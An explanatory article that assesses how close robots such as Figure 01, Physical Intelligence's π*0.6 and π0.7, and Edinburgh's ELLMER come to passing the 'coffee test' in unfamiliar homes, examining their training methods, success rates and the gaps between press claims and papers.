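The team's method, which they call Recap, combines demonstrations with practice. For espresso it went as follows.

1. *General training.* The team trained the model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, covering many tasks and several kinds of robot, and on pictures and text from the web. Making coffee was already one of the tasks.
2. *Demonstrations.* They trained it further on recordings of people doing the espresso task, so that it could make a reasonable attempt.
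3. *Attempts and corrections.* The robot then tried the task itself. In 414 episodes it worked alone. In another 429, an operator watched and took over the controls to correct mistakes. People marked whether each episode had succeeded.
4. *Scoring.* A separate, smaller neural network, called a value function, learned from the recordings to predict how far the robot was from finishing.
5. *Retraining.* The team used these predictions to label the movements in the recordings as good or bad, and trained the model again on all of them, labels included.

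The value function makes the practice useful, and the arithmetic behind it is simple. Every time step costs the robot one point, and an episode that ends in failure costs a large extra penalty. The value of a situation is the score the robot can still expect from there, so if it will probably succeed in 3,000 more steps, the value is −3,000. (The team rescales these numbers to lie between −1 and 0.) To judge a movement, the system looks 50 steps ahead and computes the *advantage*:

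advantage = points collected over the 50 steps + value afterwards − value before

Suppose the value function predicts 3,000 more steps, the robot grips the portafilter well, and 50 steps later the prediction is 2,900. The advantage is −50 − 2,900 + 3,000 = 50, so the robot is 50 steps ahead of the original prediction. If it instead grips badly and the prediction rises to 4,000, the advantage is −50 − 4,000 + 3,000 = −1,050. The bad grip gets a low score right away, even though nothing visibly goes wrong until later. This works only if the value function was trained on enough bad grips to recognise one.

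A movement whose advantage exceeds a threshold gets the label "Advantage: positive", and the rest get "Advantage: negative". The team generally set the threshold so that about 40 percent of the robot's own practice counted as positive. They labelled every operator correction positive, assuming that the operators always did the right thing. They concede that this is a simplification, since even experts are inconsistent and taking over in the middle of a movement is disruptive.

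Amin and colleagues kept the bad movements in the training data because models tend to generalise better with more data, and the label marks which examples are worth copying. When the robot goes to work, the system always supplies the positive label to prompt the kind of movement that turned out well before. In comparisons on laundry, this method beat two established ways of learning from practice by a wide margin.

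Espresso needed only one round of practice. In the version of the paper for the conference Robotics: Science and Systems, Amin and colleagues report that an average round took about 200 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100 chip. They also found that the robot did worse on the laundry task when it learned from demonstrations and corrections but not from its own solo attempts. They report that the balance between practice with corrections and solo practice varies from task to task.

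### The success rate before and after

After the practice, π∗0.6 succeeded in more than 90 percent of its attempts to make a double espresso. It made more than twice as many successful espressos per hour as the model that had learned only from demonstrations.

The success rate before the practice is less certain. Amin and colleagues show it as a bar in a chart and write that practice cut the failure rate on the hardest tasks, including espresso, by about a factor of two. If the final failure rate was just under 10 percent, the earlier model would have succeeded in slightly over 80 percent of attempts. But in its own post, the company says practice made the espresso success rate "more than double". To end above 90 percent, the rate must then have started below 50 percent, and failures would have fallen by a factor of five or more. The two descriptions can't both be right about the same pair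 of models. The paper is the more careful document, though its chart caption gives the drop in failures as "more than" a factor of two, which also fits a larger improvement.

The two accounts also differ on the longest run. The robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours straight according to the paper, and for 18 hours, from 5:30 in the morning to 11:30 at night, according to the post. The longer figure may include pauses or come from a different run. Even 13 hours is impressive for a robot that handles hot liquid, and it shows that the robot's success was not just a lucky take, which Figure's video could have been. The robot could still have made mistakes during that time, since even a robot with a 90 percent success rate has only about a 35 percent chance of making ten good espressos in a row.

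Human raters judged each attempt on several quality criteria, which the team combined into one verdict. An espresso that took 201 seconds counted as a failure, so the success rate is stricter than the coffee test, which has no time limit. It is more lenient about the human work around each attempt. Amin and colleagues write that their system "is not fully autonomous" because it relies on people to label outcomes, correct mistakes and reset the scene between episodes. These are mainly limits of the training process, but somebody also has to supply beans and clean cups because the robot's two arms cannot fetch them.

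Physical Intelligence's website presents results from a laundry business that uses its models and counts help differently. The business reports the share of total time the robot runs autonomously and how often remote specialists step in per load. These measures are probably more useful for a service, since customers care about the folded shirts and the business cares about how many specialists it has to pay. In the coffee test, a single intervention is enough to fail the attempt.

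### One machine or any machine

Amin and colleagues collected the practice data where the robot was going to work and tested it "in that same setting", with the same grinder, espresso machine and arms. The 90 percent therefore measures the robot's *reliability*, meaning how often it succeeds when it repeats a task under much the same conditions. The coffee test measures transfer, meaning whether a robot can make coffee in a kitchen that is new to it.

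Making more cups on the same machine gives better evidence of a robot's reliability on that machine, but not of whether its skill transfers to others. If the robot made 1,000 espressos and 900 were good, we would know its success rate on that machine to within about two percentage points, but we would still have a sample of only one espresso machine. A robot that tried one cup on each of 20 unfamiliar machines and succeeded on ten would have a lower success rate but be a much stronger candidate for the coffee test.

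Practice in one place also doesn't train the robot to do anything more general. If it locks in the portafilter by relying on where that one machine stands or how far its handle turns, that method works every time and the value function scores it well. The problem would appear only on a different machine. In Korn Ferry's *The Robot Revolution* (2026), Gary McMurray of the Georgia Institute of Technology said the goal for household robots is to learn "how to do the laundry in any washing machine in any setting", rather than to load one particular machine.

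The company's next model reduced the need for practice. According to *π0.7* (2026), a general-purpose model of that name operates an espresso machine "out of the box" about as well as models that had specialised in the task through practice. This is an advance because it removes the special training that produced the 90 percent. But "out of the box" means that the model had no further training for this task, not that the machine was new to it. Espresso-making may well have been part of its general training. The company's announcement, Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), more cautiously reports "first signs" that the model can combine known skills to use new kitchen appliances.

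Physical Intelligence has made it easier to specialise a robot. In March 2026 it published a way to improve a robot at precise tasks with a few hours of data, and in October it opened its models to outside customers, who can upload recordings, train a model on them and run it on their own robots. A café could teach a robot to use its own espresso machine this way. This partly answers Hall's argument that a coffee robot would have to be a general learner to be worth building, because the general learning can happen at the company, with a short period of specialisation at each site. In the coffee test, however, the robot gets no practice in the kitchen beforehand.

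### Eight hours a day of the same cup

People produce the data for all this, and a growing industry employs them. In *How to train your robot, over and over*, a Los Angeles Times story, Christopher (2026) describes Fernando Flores, who can spend eight hours a day pouring the same cup of coffee. Flores is a "senior robotic pilot" at Encord, a San Francisco startup that records movement data and sells it to robot makers. He uses mechanical controllers to make a pair of robot arms lift a coffee pot, pour into a mug and put the pot back. He then checks for spills, empties the mug into the pot by hand and starts again, hundreds of times.

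Encord charges up to $1,000 for an hour of data, according to the Miami Herald's reprint, *Silicon Valley's humanoid robots are learning how to do your job*. At that price, ten hours of recordings would cost a robot maker only $10,000, but ten thousand hours would cost $10 million. Physical Intelligence used tens of thousands of hours for its general training, though its own operators probably recorded most of them at a lower cost. The story names Toyota's research institute and Weave, which makes laundry-folding robots, among Encord's clients. It does not link Flores's pouring to Figure or Physical Intelligence.

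The business exists partly because Figure's approach misses some useful data. Robot trainers used to strap phones to their foreheads and film themselves doing chores, but film doesn't capture the force, torque and grip that a robot hand needs. A person who does the chores by controlling the robot's own arms records those too.

Flores often spills, and when he does, he deletes the attempt. "Typically, we don't want any mistakes," he said. Deleting spills makes sense if a customer wants clean examples to copy, but a robot trained only on perfect pours has no examples of how to recover from a spill. Recap was designed to provide them. It keeps and labels the robot's mistakes, and operators take over when something goes wrong to show the robot how to recover.

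Flores also works on transfer in a small way, by changing the objects around the coffee maker and moving the mug so that a model trained on the recordings cannot rely on a fixed layout. Encord has built a furnished replica of an American home, with a living room, kitchen and bathroom, in its facility in Hayward, California. This is the closest any of this work comes to the "average American home" in the popular version of the test, but it has only one kitchen. How far a robot's skill extends to other kitchens depends on how many different kitchens went into the data, and the story does not include that number.

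An opinion piece in The Robot Report, a trade publication, argues that much of the industry is training robots the wrong way. According to the piece, a robot that needs fresh human demonstrations for everything new is "essentially just a labor system", and people might as well do the chores themselves. The piece accepts teleoperation as a temporary measure for narrow, repetitive tasks in controlled settings, but criticizes companies for counting demonstrations and hours of footage, which do not show whether a robot can handle anything new.

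The complaint about the numbers is fair and applies to Figure's ten hours. The comparison with human labour seems overstated, because any number of robots can learn from one pour that Flores records, whereas a barista's pour makes one cup. The economics depend on how often a new kitchen requires new recordings. The critic is right if every home needs its own set, but the labour of recording will matter little if one set covers a million homes.

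Some of the same workers may end up operating deployed robots remotely. Encord plans a center where hundreds of operators will take control of deployed robots that get stuck, and its co-founder expects to move the work to cheaper places later. A San Francisco cleaning service called Gatsby has already had an operator in Mexico steer a humanoid as it cleaned an American home. Services like these may well bring robots into kitchens sooner than full autonomy would. They also make condition 5 harder to check, because a robot that is autonomous 95 percent of the time looks the same as a fully autonomous one until it gets stuck.

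### The two robots against the six conditions

"Not shown" means that the published evidence does not settle the point either way.

| Condition | Figure 01, January 2024 | π∗0.6, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The home is unfamiliar | No: the company's headquarters | No: the place where it had practised |
| 2. The robot finds the kitchen | Not shown | No: the arms cannot travel |
| 3. The robot finds the supplies | No: cup in position, water tank full | No: everything within reach of fixed arms |
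| 4. The robot works an unfamiliar machine or brewing method | No: the machine from the training video | No: the machine it had practised on |
| 5. No physical help or teleoperation | Not shown: Adcock described it as autonomous, but somebody set up the cup and water | Yes in solo attempts, though people reset the scene between episodes |
| 6. The robot serves a drinkable cup | Not shown | Yes, in more than 90 percent of attempts |

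The "yes" for condition 5 covers only part of the test. Hall's rule against physical help applies to the whole errand, from the front door to the served cup. π∗0.6 started with the machine in front of it, so its two good marks apply only to the last few minutes.

A barista kiosk, the kind of booth in airports and shopping centers where a robot arm makes drinks behind glass, would get nearly the same marks. The builders fix the grinder, the machine and the cups in place, so the arm can repeat stored movements and needs little or no ability to interpret images. Kiosks serve drinkable coffee without an operator but would fail the first four conditions completely. Ken Goldberg, a robotics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told Korn Ferry that a humanoid can serve an espresso but that "there are other better and cheaper ways to do that", and a kiosk is one of them.

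The checklist misses a difference here because it records what a robot did but not how. If the portafilter is a hand's width from its usual spot, an arm that replays stored movements will miss it. π∗0.6 bases its movements on camera images and was trained to recover from mistakes, so it would have a good chance of picking the portafilter up. Physical Intelligence has not reported how it performs with a different espresso machine.

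## The University of Edinburgh's coffee-making robot

Figure 01 and π∗0.6 each had a coffee machine in front of them, but a robot arm at the University of Edinburgh started with a vague request for a hot drink. It had to work out that coffee would do, find a mug and pour water from a kettle. Mon-Williams, Li and colleagues (2025) describe the system, ELLMER ("embodied large-language-model-enabled robot"), in *Embodied large language models enable robots to complete complex tasks*, published in the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence*. ELLMER uses OpenAI's GPT-4, a large language model, which is a neural network that learns from huge amounts of text to produce text of its own.

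π∗0.6 learned its movements from recordings and practice. In ELLMER, people supplied the basic movements as examples in computer code, and GPT-4 chose among them and adapted them to the request.

### One request from start to finish

Somebody told the robot "I'm tired, with friends due for cake soon" and asked for a hot drink and a plate decorated with a random animal. The system handled the request in five steps.

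1. *Input.* Speech recognition software turned the request into text. GPT-4 received the text together with a picture of the scene from a depth camera, which also records how far away things are.
2. *Planning.* GPT-4 settled on coffee and split the job into smaller ones. The robot announced that it would find a mug, scoop coffee, pour hot water and then look for something to draw with, "likely a pen".
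3. *Retrieval.* The system looked up relevant examples in a stored library of robot code.
4. *Writing code.* GPT-4 adapted the examples into a program in the Python language and sent it to the robot's controller, which runs only functions that the team has defined in advance.
5. *Moving and correcting.* The arm carried out the program while camera and force readings corrected it. When the robot put down the mug, for instance, a peak in the upward force told the program that the mug had reached the surface.

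The third step is called *retrieval-augmented generation*. In its usual form, the software cuts the library into passages and turns each into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that passages with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. It does the same with the request and compares the two:

similarity = (q · s) / (|q| |s|)

Here q is the vector for the request and s is the vector for a passage. The result is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The highest-scoring passages go to GPT-4 along with the request, so a step about pouring water should bring up the pouring example and leave out the drawing one. The team used the simplest version available, uploading the library as a text file to OpenAI's service for customised GPTs, which handled the retrieval.

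### What the team had prepared

The library held examples of pouring liquids, scooping powders, picking things up and putting them down, handing things over, drawing, and opening doors with unknown mechanisms. The team also gave the system the *affordances* of the kettle, the spoon and the door handles in advance, meaning where to grip each object and what it can do. Fixed safety limits kept the gripper from moving faster than 5 centimetres a second, pushing with more than 20 newtons (roughly the weight of two litres of water) or leaving a workspace 1.1 metres long, 0.6 metres wide and 1 metre high.

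GPT-4 chose the drink and the order of the steps based on the request and the scene, including which ingredients were in view. If no mug was in view, the plan could have the arm open a cupboard. GPT-4 also chose the amount and direction of force to apply, using criteria in the library that could differ by object. The force sensor's readings determined when to stop pouring.

The system decided where to look for a mug, but it opened the drawer using an example it already had. The example worked even when the system did not know in advance how the drawer would open.

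This division of labour complicates Hall's argument that a hand-coded coffee robot would be a waste of money. ELLMER's skills are partly hand-coded but its planning is general, and the same scooping and pouring would probably work for cocoa. A pod machine would be harder because the listed skills do not include pressing buttons. Somebody would have to add an example for that, and for every other appliance that works in a new way.

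### Why a kettle calls for a force sensor

A robot filling a mug often cannot see the water rise, because the kettle, the gripper or the side of the mug blocks its camera. Even a clear view may not help much. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *FlowVLA* that during a steady pour the picture and the arm's position hardly change while the poured amount keeps growing. A robot may therefore see much the same thing after pouring 100 grams as after 200, although it should continue in one case and stop in the other.

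The weight of the kettle does change. ELLMER's sensor sits between the arm and the gripper and reports forces 100 times a second. If the kettle is nearly still, the upward force needed to hold it is its mass times g, the acceleration due to gravity, so a drop in the force gives the mass of water that has left:

ΔF ≈ Δm × g

Pouring out 100 grams of water reduces the force by about 1 newton. The arm must be nearly still for this measurement, because accelerating a mass also takes force and the sensor's reading combines the two. If the arm accelerates a 1-kilogram kettle upward at 0.5 metres per second squared, the reading rises by 0.5 newtons, the same change as adding about 50 grams of water.

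Mon-Williams and colleagues' results fit this. With a slow tilt, the robot was off by about 5.4 grams per 100 grams poured. That is about a tablespoon for a 250-gram mug, too little to spoil a cup of instant coffee. With a tilt 7.5 times as fast, the error approached 20 grams for every second of pouring, which could overflow the mug. (They give the tilting speeds, 4 and 30, in metres per second, but the arm could not move nearly that fast, so they almost certainly mean degrees per second.)

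Robots had used force readings to pour before ELLMER. In *Pouring by Feel* (2023), a robot that relied on the torques in its own joints came within about 10 millilitres of the target on average, while touch sensors in its fingertips were of little use. ELLMER's contribution was to let programs written by a language model use force readings.

Yang and colleagues' experiments suggest how accurately robots can pour using such readings. They had robots pour 100, 200 or 300 grams of water from a coffee pot without a scale. An earlier vision-language-action model from Physical Intelligence, which had no force readings, was off by 67 grams on average, and nearly doubling its demonstrations did not reduce the error. Two models with force readings finished the job about twice as often once they had hold of the pot, but were still off by 50 and 102 grams. A much simpler method replayed a person's movements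 and treated the drop in load as the weight of the water poured, much as ELLMER does. It was off by 96 grams on average, partly because it counted only the water poured after the flow became steady. Calibrating it against a scale reduced the error to 20 grams.

The team's own system, which keeps a running estimate of the poured mass and allows for the water that still comes out as the pot tilts back, reduced the error to 13 grams. It finished the task with an amount within 10 percent of the target in only 54 percent of attempts, largely because it often failed to grasp the pot. With a kettle, for which the team trained a separate model, it did so in 25 percent of attempts. A slight delay in stopping matters more with the kettle because its wide opening lets the water out quickly.

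These robots had to find and grasp the pot in varying positions, so their results are not directly comparable with ELLMER's 5.4 grams. But they suggest that a pouring routine tuned to one kettle at one speed would be less accurate with an unfamiliar one.

### The experiments

Mon-Williams and colleagues tested whether ELLMER would let a robot make a cup of coffee for a person. They used a Kinova Gen3 arm with seven joints and a two-fingered gripper, and supplied a kettle, a white mug, drawers and a coffee pot. They report that the robot made the drink and drew the animal, and that each task took up to four minutes. They write that the robot completed the task in "one shot", which seems to mean that a single request was enough. The main text gives neither the number of coffee attempts nor a success rate, so, as with Figure's video, we don't know how often the robot would succeed.

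That number matters because small risks of failure add up over a long task. Wei, Liao and colleagues (2025) report in *Human-taught sensory-control synergy for universal robotic grasping* that a robot at Tsinghua University grasped everyday objects successfully 95.2 percent of the time. Even at that rate, a robot that needed five such grasps to make a coffee would complete all of them only 78 percent of the time.

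The Edinburgh robot's vision software found the white mug every time under the experimental conditions. It succeeded about 90 percent of the time when 20 to 30 percent of the mug was hidden, and about 20 percent of the time when 80 to 90 percent was hidden. In pilot work it did not always recognise the other items needed for a hot drink. It confused objects of similar shape and missed some that were absent from its training data.

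The team also compared ways of giving GPT-4 the library, without using the robot. They had a language model write 80 requests like those a person might make, covering the kinds of task in the library, and scored the resulting plans for "faithfulness", meaning that a plan contains nothing false or made up. GPT-4 scored 0.74 with the whole library in its prompt and 0.88 with retrieval. Retrieval also raised the score of the older GPT-3.5 from 0.78 to 0.86, and that of Zephyr, a small open model, from 0.37 to 0.44. This is decent evidence for retrieval, but a faithful plan can still fail when the arm tries it, and requests modelled on the library do not cover cases where it has no suitable example.

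The main disturbance was that the mug's position could change while the robot worked. The system tracked the mug and the person's hand. The article does not report how often anyone moved the mug or how often the robot adjusted to its new position.

### A "busy kitchen"

The university's press release, *Coffee-making robot breaks new ground for AI machines* (2025), described a robot that can prepare coffee "in a busy kitchen". According to the release, the robot searches for a mug by working out how to open drawers with mechanisms "it has never encountered before", and adapts "seamlessly" if somebody bumps or moves the mug.

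The article is more modest, describing the setting as "realistic, although reasonably constrained". The word "seamlessly" is hard to reconcile with the reported numbers, because the vision software located objects only about once every three seconds. If the mug moved just after an update, the arm could head for the old spot for up to three seconds, and it would then need another four to cover 20 centimetres. According to the article, slow detection held the robot back. The drawer mechanism may well have been new to the robot, but the team had supplied the knowledge of handles.

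The claims changed again as the story spread. The University of Edinburgh (2025) specified instant coffee in the version on its School of Informatics site. SciTechDaily's *Meet the Coffee-Making Robot That Learns and Adapts in Real Time* (2025) changed this to ground coffee, which would have left grounds in the cup, since none of the steps involves a filter. It also described the robot as "learning", but nothing in the article suggests that the robot got better at making coffee with practice, and its library grows when people add to it.

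The system can cope with changes in a room that its makers know. Mon-Williams and colleagues write that its stored functions incorporate "known uncertainties". The makers foresaw that the mug might move, that the amount of coffee in a spoonful might vary and that a drawer might open in an unexpected way, and they gave the robot a way to measure and respond to each. This is a real advance on an arm that repeats stored movements.

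In an unfamiliar home, some of the uncertainties can't be known in advance. The mugs may hang from hooks behind a plant, or the coffee jar may have a screw lid, which none of the listed skills covers. The Edinburgh researchers found that their vision system worked well as long as they avoided problems such as objects unlike those in its training data, but a robot visiting a home has no control over which objects are there. Lockwood's requirement that we fully understand a problem before programming a task was largely met in the Edinburgh room, but would not be met in a stranger's kitchen.

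The team could have tested the difference with the same robot by taking the arm to ten other kitchens, leaving the library unchanged and counting the cups of coffee the robot made. They would first have had to set up the camera and align it with the arm, as they had done with a printed marker. They do not report such a trial.

### The authors' limits and what came next

Mon-Williams and colleagues explicitly assume that the vision software correctly identifies the objects in the scene and that the robot already has a full account of how to use the utensils. Neither assumption is safe in an unfamiliar home. The preprint *Enabling robots to follow abstract instructions and complete complex dynamic tasks* (Mon-Williams, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes vision as the main limit on performance.

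Both versions add that the robot reacts to changes but struggles to revise its plan. It can scoop more coffee or try another drawer, but it cannot easily switch tasks halfway through unless somebody has programmed the switch. The researchers suggest consulting the language model more often during the task. They also want better models of how liquid flows from different containers, and a three-dimensional map of the space around the arm, since they had assumed that the low-level controls would avoid obstacles.

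Other groups have run into similar limits. *ARRC* (2025) describes a robot planner that also retrieves from a library, which the paper calls "curated and static", and excludes tasks that need precise force control. In August 2026 a review, *Towards general embodied intelligence* (2026), praised ELLMER's use of force and vision for coffee-making, but judged that most systems of this general kind had been confined to simplified settings or single robots. Mon-Williams's page at the University of Edinburgh gives a different current focus, how people collaborate on tasks such as cooking. Researchers have begun to give force readings to much newer language models, as in *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) and *Contact Harness* (2026).

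### ELLMER against the six conditions

| Condition | ELLMER, March 2025 |
|---|---|
| 1. The home is unfamiliar | No: a setting that the team designed |
| 2. The robot finds the kitchen | No: the arm started within reach of everything |
| 3. The robot finds the supplies | Partly: it could search for a mug, in a small space with known kinds of object |
| 4. The robot works an unfamiliar machine or brewing method | No: the team had told it how to handle the kettle and spoon |
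| 5. No physical help or teleoperation | Not shown: the robot ran on its own code, but people probably helped with the kettle and the cup |
| 6. The robot serves a drinkable cup | Probably, at least once |

ELLMER does better on condition 3 than Figure 01 and π∗0.6, which both got a plain "no". On condition 6, the evidence for ELLMER is weaker than for π∗0.6, which has a success rate.

Condition 5 is in doubt because people appear to have physically helped the robot, which Hall's rule forbids. GPT-4 wrote the program that moved the arm, so a hidden operator is not the concern. But none of the skills listed in the paper covers filling a kettle or switching it on, so somebody probably boiled the water. The university's photograph also shows the arm pouring into a cup that a person is holding. A hand-held cup is a harder target than one on a table, but holding it still counts as physical help.

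## Robots in homes they had not seen

Nobody seems to have claimed that a robot has made coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Two searches of news coverage from June to December 2026, one for coffee made in an unfamiliar kitchen and one for a robot passing the Wozniak test, found no such claim in headlines or summaries. The searches did not cover each maker separately, so they could have missed a claim by 1X, Sunday Robotics, Google DeepMind or Tesla. But a company whose robot had passed a famous test would probably have told reporters.

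The best evidence of how robots perform in unfamiliar homes comes from chores other than making coffee. Robots have put dishes in sinks, made beds and folded towels in homes that were not in their training data. One robot has also learned to use an air fryer from spoken instructions.

### Coffee behind a counter

At least two robots made coffee for the public in 2026, both at fixed workplaces. In Beijing, a single humanoid grinds the beans, prepares the drinks and serves the customers at a 24-hour café (Kurfürst, 2026, *Kavárnu v Pekingu řídí humanoidní robot, pokořil i rekord*). It set a Guinness record by making 202 drinks in an hour, or about one every 18 seconds, whereas π∗0.6 had up to 200 seconds to make a double espresso. A robot can almost certainly keep up the Beijing robot's pace only if the cups, beans and machine are always where it expects them.

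*两分钟做一杯咖啡，服务机器人正走进更多生活场景* (陈, 2026), a short video report for the Beijing News, describes a slower machine from Yunji, a Beijing company that makes service robots. The machine makes an Americano or a latte in two minutes and can copy a customer's uploaded picture into the milk foam. Trade fairs, shops and hotels already use such machines. Like the barista kiosks, both robots fail the first three conditions, and probably the fourth, since their makers or operators chose the equipment.

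### Familiar chores in three new homes

In April 2025, Physical Intelligence published *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025), which describes a vision-language-action model that controls a robot with a wheeled base, a body that moves up and down, and two arms with two-fingered grippers. The robot did long chores, such as cleaning a kitchen, in homes entirely new to it. To the researchers' knowledge, no earlier system that learned its movements from data had done this.

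The team had about 400 hours of recordings of such robots doing chores in about 100 homes, which supplied only 2.4 percent of the examples in the first phase of training. The rest came from arms fixed to a surface in many other homes, robots in laboratories, and pictures and text on the web. The laboratory recordings included grinding coffee beans, which the team gives as an example of a task with little bearing on tidying.

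Like its successor π∗0.6, π0.5 names the next subtask before it works out the movement, so its prediction splits into two parts:

P(subtask, movement | images, request) = P(subtask | images, request) × P(movement | images, subtask)

The split matters for new homes because the two parts can learn from different sources. Pictures from the web can help the model recognise a drying rack it has never seen, and recordings of other robots can help it grasp a cup.

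Black and colleagues tested π0.5 in the kitchens and bedrooms of three real homes. The chores were to put an item in a drawer, dishes in a sink and clothes in a laundry basket, with ten trials per chore. The robot got a short request and decided on the steps itself. Many of the chores took two to five minutes, and the team reports that the robot succeeded consistently in each home.

Three details of the test make this less impressive than it sounds:

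- *The choice of homes.* The paper does not say who lived in the three homes or who picked them, only that they were absent from the training data. Hall wanted a householder with no connection to the team. An employee's apartment could be new to the robot and still suit it, and the choice matters because the researchers concede that unfamiliar drawer handles and stiff cabinets remained a problem.
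- *The scoring.* Each score is a share of points. For the dishes, the robot got one point for each of four items it picked up and another for each one it put in the sink. A robot that picked up all four and dropped them on the floor would score 50 percent.
- *The cancelled runs.* The team removed runs that it had cancelled because the robot broke down, time ran out or something else went wrong. If it had cancelled two runs out of ten and the other eight averaged 85 percent, the reported score would be 85. With the cancelled runs counted as zero, it would be 68.

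The chores were also in the training data. Only the rooms and objects were new, so the test measured whether a robot can do a familiar chore in an unfamiliar place, which is still a large part of the coffee test.

### How much does knowing the home help?

Black and colleagues also tried to measure how much worse a robot performs in an unfamiliar home. They trained versions of the model on recordings from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations, using the same number of different examples for each version. Average scores on four chores, now including making a bed, generally rose with the number of locations. Since the amount of data was the same, the improvement must have come from its variety.

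They then trained a version on recordings from the test homes. The version trained in 104 other locations did about as well. A version trained on recordings from the test homes, but without the recordings of other robots and the web data, did significantly worse than either.

This result bears on Muehlhauser's worry about cheats such as mapping a home in advance. Once the robot had practised in a hundred other places, it would have gained little on these four chores from access to the home beforehand. This suggests that the first condition, an unfamiliar home, is less of an obstacle than it seemed when Wozniak and Hall were writing.

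Prior access to a home would probably help much more with making coffee, though. In the test, the dishes stood near the sink and the item for the drawer lay on the counter, so the robot needed to know little about the particular home. To make coffee, it needs to know which cabinet holds the filters and what the buttons on the coffee machine do. The equal scores may also mean that something else, such as clumsy grippers, held both models back. The team also made this comparison in mock homes, which were rooms it had furnished for testing.

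A mock home is useful for research because every version of the model can attempt the same chore in the same room. Black and colleagues found that scores in the mock rooms were representative of those in the three real homes, so a mock home seems a fair substitute for a real one when testing tidying.

I would not expect that to hold for coffee.

People who furnish a mock kitchen for a robot are likely to supply one clean machine, plugged in, with the coffee beside it. A real home has problems that nobody planned. The jar may be behind the flour, yesterday's grounds may still be in the filter, and the machine may not start until somebody descales it. Encord's replica of an American home has the same weakness as a mock kitchen.

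### What had transferred by February 2026

*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) is the broadest survey of household robots. It was published by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI. Rivière and Denain reviewed the public evidence on robots that act without human control and rated each task on a five-step scale, from "early research stage" to "production deployment". When interpreting demonstrations, they do not assume transfer unless somebody has explicitly shown it.

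| Chore | Rating, February 2026 | Transfer to new homes or objects |
|---|---|---|
| Folding basic laundry | Validated in lab | Shown: a Physical Intelligence model could fold 50 new items in a new home |
| Tidying a bedroom | Validated in lab | Shown: π0.5, though often not on the first try |
| Cleaning a kitchen | Significant limits in lab | Partly shown: wiping surfaces and putting things away |
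| Watering plants | Significant limits in lab | Not shown |
| Taking out the trash | Significant limits in lab | Not shown |
| Cooking simple meals | Early research stage | Not shown |

Making coffee was not one of the tasks, but it requires skills from several of them, mostly those the robots did worse at. Watering plants, for example, requires carrying a vessel around a home and pouring from it. One humanoid that tried it poured water on the leaves and the floor, and a demonstration by 1X's Neo did not appear to be autonomous. Making coffee also shares some of the difficulties of cooking, such as kitchens that vary greatly and timing mistakes that can be impossible to undo.

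Even for laundry and tidying, Rivière and Denain list two harder kinds of transfer as unsolved. The first is transfer to new appliance controls. Apart from using dishwashers, robots had done little with kitchen appliances beyond simple actions such as closing a microwave. The second is transfer to objects in an unexpected state, such as a dishwasher that is nearly full or a plate with dried food on it. A coffee test would involve both, since the coffee machine might well have an unfamiliar control panel and an empty water tank.

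The robots took two to ten times as long as people, but this matters much less because Hall set no time limit and a householder could rest while waiting.

### An air fryer and a French press

Two months later, Physical Intelligence reported progress on the first of those gaps. Its general-purpose model π0.7 could make espresso without special practice, but that task was in its training data. The more interesting trials in *π0.7* involve tasks for which the company had deliberately collected no robot recordings.

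In one task, a robot pressed down the plunger of a French press, a jug with a filter that pushes the coffee grounds to the bottom. In others, it scooped rice into a rice cooker and wiped a pair of headphones. The model managed such short tasks from a plain request. Pressing the plunger is only one step in making coffee, but the robot had not been taught this brewing method.

Longer tasks were harder. Cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer takes several stages and up to five minutes, and the company writes that simply asking the robot to do it "would not work". A person had to guide it step by step with instructions such as "pick up the sweet potato" and "open the air fryer". With this coaching, π0.7 did much better than the company's earlier models. It did better still when a second model supplied pictures of how the scene should look a few seconds later. These pictures show details that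 a short instruction leaves out, such as how to hold a handle.

The company then used the coaching sessions to train a model that replaced the coach, giving the robot its next instruction based on the scene and the steps so far. On five tasks, the robot worked autonomously about as well as it had with a live coach, and nobody had to steer its arms to record new movements.

Hall lets the robot ask the householder questions, so, read literally, the rules of the coffee test would allow a robot to ask "what next?" at every step. But a person who names each step is doing the planning, as a remote operator would. Black and colleagues used the same kind of spoken guidance to collect some of their training data, and they describe it as "teleoperating" the robot with language. It seems fairer to let the householder answer questions about the home but to count a run with step-by-step coaching as assisted.

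The version that worked without a coach had already practised the task. Hall's rules do not forbid practice, but his 10-year-old would practise in other people's kitchens. The coached sessions covered particular tasks, probably on the same appliances the robot used later, so they do not show that it could operate a different air fryer.

π0.7 also went into new rooms. Robots attempted 14 scenarios in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were absent from the training data, each with three to six instructions to follow in order, such as tidying things away or wiping up a spill. The company reports a high success rate, but it counts individual instructions. A robot that follows 90 percent of instructions would get through five in a row only about 59 percent of the time.

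### How far 60 to 80 percent goes

π0.7 often had success rates above 90 percent on tasks from its training data, and 60 to 80 percent on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. Some of that shortfall may be due to the hardware. In one trial, the model folded shirts with a pair of large industrial arms for which the company had no laundry recordings, and succeeded 80 percent of the time. Ten experienced operators, who had never folded shirts with those arms either, succeeded 80.6 percent of the time by teleoperation.

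As a rough illustration, suppose making coffee consists of three new tasks: finding the supplies, working the machine and serving the cup. If a robot succeeds at each 60 to 80 percent of the time, independently of the others, it would complete all three 22 to 51 percent of the time. A team that made five attempts would then have a 70 to 97 percent chance of at least one good cup. The three tasks may well be harder than those the company tried, but the estimate suggests that a team could film one success long before it has a robot that succeeds in most homes.

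Physical Intelligence finds it hard to say which tasks are truly new, because its training data contains so many scenes that related skills may appear somewhere under another label. This caution applies to any test of transfer. Similar appliances appeared in the company's videos of people and in recordings from other sources, but not in its own robot data. In a coffee test, condition 1 is easier to verify than condition 4, because a team can check fairly easily whether it has ever recorded anything in a particular home, but it is much harder to check whether a popular coffee machine appears anywhere in its videos.

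### Figure's 30 homes

Figure has now run the largest of these tests in real homes. On 17 September 2026, the company reported that robots using its Helix 2.5 model completed 56 percent of their trials in 30 unfamiliar homes. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that the chores were tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds. A trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole chore.

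Figure's rule is much stricter than the scoring for π0.5. A robot that picked up four dishes and put three of them in the sink would score 88 percent under Black and colleagues' point system and zero under Figure's rule. So the 56 percent does not show that Figure's robots are worse than π0.5. It is also easier to interpret, because a householder wants to know how often the bed gets made.

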